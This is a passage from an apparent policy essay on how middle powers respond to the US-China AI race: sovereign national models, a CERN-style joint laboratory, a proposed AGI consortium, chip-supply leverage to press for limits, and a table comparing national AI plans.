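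Countries that rely on foreign AI could lose access to it. In June, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, though the request was short-lived. Von der Leyen told a summit in Paris this month that Europe had watched both the United States and China "restrict access to advanced technologies" over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Open Chinese models offer some protection, because a country can keep using a model it has already downloaded. But they may fall well behind the most advanced models, and the experts who advised the Commission called weaker models an imperfect substitute.

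Bae argues that global partnerships cannot replace a country's own AI capability, which is also essential in cybersecurity, according to The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*. A national model can also run on secret government data and suit local needs, and the engineers who build it will understand foreign models better. Following the leading countries costs less than leading, so a country can achieve a surprising amount with a moderate budget.

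A national model doesn't give a country much independence, however. About 83 per cent of the money for South Korea's frontier project would go on American chips, so the country would be replacing one American supplier with another. It would also have to keep paying, because a model that is good today will be ordinary in a year. I think a national model makes most sense as insurance against a supplier cutting a country off while AI progress is fairly steady. In an intelligence explosion, having 10,000 chips and a model a few months behind the leaders would offer little protection.

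### A CERN for AI

Several countries could share the cost of a joint AI laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954, when none of them could match American spending on particle accelerators. CERN eventually overtook the Americans. Supporters hope an AI laboratory could do the same, and that its scientists would take more care over safety because they would have no investors to please.

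CERN had advantages that an AI laboratory would lack. It had no commercial competitors and could take 14 years from approving its largest machine to switching it on, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. CERN's founding treaty also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Publishing an AI model that can find flaws in the world's software would be reckless. The laboratory's members could keep such a model secret, but they would then have to decide who may use it and for what.

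The European laboratory follows CERN in pooling equipment and working across borders, though it is much smaller relative to its rivals. It would add another competitor to the race, though a fairly slow and open one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested a more radical plan that would end the race, in which a multinational AGI consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. That would remove the pressure to cut corners, but it would also concentrate enormous power in one place, and the United States and China would have to give up their lead. Similarly, in 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed, largely because the United States would not give up its bombs before inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspections until it did.

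### Pressing for limits

Countries that can't win the race have the most to gain from stopping it. In the example used earlier, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster if both superpowers race, each superpower scores −10 on average. A third country that loses 10 whoever wins scores −19, because it shares the risk of disaster and has no chance of winning. An ally of the winner might do better, which is one reason America's allies have not pushed harder to stop the race.

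Small countries have started arms control before. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations in 1958 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and nearly every country has joined the treaty that followed in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted that treaty. Canada led the effort that produced a treaty banning landmines in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the treaty.

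A few of these countries could do more than campaign. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has two of the three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need, and Japan supplies essential chip-making materials. Together they could slow everyone's supply of new chips. Japan's plan makes "strategic indispensability" a goal, and the Commission's experts want Europe to assess its own leverage, but in both cases the aim is bargaining power and access rather than limits on AI. If these countries used their leverage to slow the race, they would lose some of their best exports and anger the United States, which protects most of them. Restricting supply would also not affect the millions of chips already installed, and any agreement would still need inspections that the two superpowers accept.

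Limits are therefore the hardest option to achieve, but they are the only one that would help much if Bae is right about the speed gap. None of these governments has centred its AI plan on them.

| | Defined target | Dated steps | Money | Who is responsible | Rule for arrival or danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AGI, loosely described | Institute by end of 2026; frontier project from March 2027 | 4.7 trillion won requested for the frontier project; no sum for the institute | Science ministry | Risk duties above 10^26 calculations |
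| EU and the joint laboratory | Frontier AI, not AGI | Laboratory opens in spring 2027 | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | Commission; the new consortium and laboratory | Commission can order a dangerous model off the market |
| United Kingdom | None for AGI | More public computing by 2030 | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit | Science and technology department | Tests, with no power to block |
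| Japan | None for AGI | Five years of aid | About 1 trillion yen planned | AI headquarters and ministries | None for AGI |
| India | None for AGI | Five-year mission from 2024 | About 104 billion rupees | Electronics and IT ministry | None for AGI |
| Russia | "Strong" AI, as research | 2030, for other targets | No separate sum for strong AI | Cabinet, reporting to the president | None for AGI |
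| United Arab Emirates | None for AGI | World leader in AI by 2031 | Mostly through state-linked companies | AI minister | None for AGI |
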